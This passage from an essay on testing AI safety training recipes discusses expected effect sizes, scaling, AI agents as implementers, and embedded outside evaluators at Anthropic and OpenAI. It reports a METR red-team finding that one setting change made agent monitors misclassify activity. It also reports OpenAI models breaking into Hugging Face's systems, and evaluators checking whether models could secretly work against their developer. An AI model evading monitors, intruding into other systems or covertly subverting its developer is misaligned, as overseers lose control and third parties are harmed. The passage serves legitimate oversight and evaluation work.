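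The organisers should expect a smaller effect than the author reported. According to the paper with the 33 guidelines, replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the originals. Nobody knows whether the same is true in AI safety. Planning for half the published effect requires about four times as many runs as planning for the full effect.

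The result may not apply to larger models. In Baines and colleagues' experiments, midtraining helped one model about three times as much as another with undemonstrated rules. Teams can partly check for this by testing models of several sizes. If the invented recipe's effect were 15 points on a small model, 10 on one ten times larger and 5 on one ten times larger again, teams would have little reason to expect any effect on frontier models. A steady effect across all three sizes would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the recipe works on frontier models.

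University groups also differ from companies in staff, computing power and deadlines, so the variation among twelve of these groups is only a rough guide to the variation among six large developers.

### AI agents as implementers

Researchers could also give the recipe to AI agents, as Chen and colleagues did with human ideas. Fresh copies of one agent have the same skill, and they have no stake in either arm unless their instructions suggest one. Researchers can therefore use them to repeat both arms a hundred times under nearly identical conditions.

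If the agents succeed using only the written recipe, the recipe is sufficient, but if they fail, a skilled human team might still succeed. Either way, the trial has only one implementer, though using agents from several developers would add a little variety.

Paskov and colleagues describe a more modest use for agents in studies of people, as extra participants in a pilot to find badly designed tasks cheaply. They warn against substituting agents for people. That warning will matter less for training recipes if developers hand this work over to agents, because a trial with agents will then test the implementers that actually do the work.

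### Evaluators inside the companies

The remaining option is an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as its own risk or alignment researchers, including access to staff, documents and live systems. Most outside evaluators have instead tested finished or nearly finished models over the internet.

Charnock and colleagues describe two early attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. METR found, among other things, that changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, so monitors were much less likely to check it. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't question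 the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to become continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They would let the developer remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and others, adds that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company or accept payment that depends on what they find.

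Two such programmes now exist. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

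OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, Goodfire will study models during training, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice.

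Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the design closest to a trial, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Six people will test four such claims at OpenAI over four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One claim is that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers. To check it, the evaluators have to look at what the training rewarded, as in the audits of exposed chains of thought.

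Critics say OpenAI has delivered less than its chief executive promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors have narrow tasks, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. thezvi is glad the programme exists and has credible partners, but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

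Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This restriction would matter a great deal in a trial of a recipe, because a fidelity check needs information such as an engineer's remark that the team skipped the raters' accuracy test, which the official documents may not mention.

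Embedded evaluators could help run a trial by keeping the random assignments secret until each run starts, checking that both arms get equal effort, and counting unrecorded attempts. But their presence doesn't create a control arm. METR can watch OpenAI's largest training run closely and still not know how the model would have turned out without a particular safeguard.

The company can test the evaluators, as it would a fidelity audit, by planting a few known faults and reporting how many they caught.

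METR has agreements with both companies, so it could run the same fidelity audit at each, which would be fairer than using separate evaluators. It would also need equal access to both. Otherwise, it might find more mistakes at the company whose engineers talk to it freely only because that company had hidden less.
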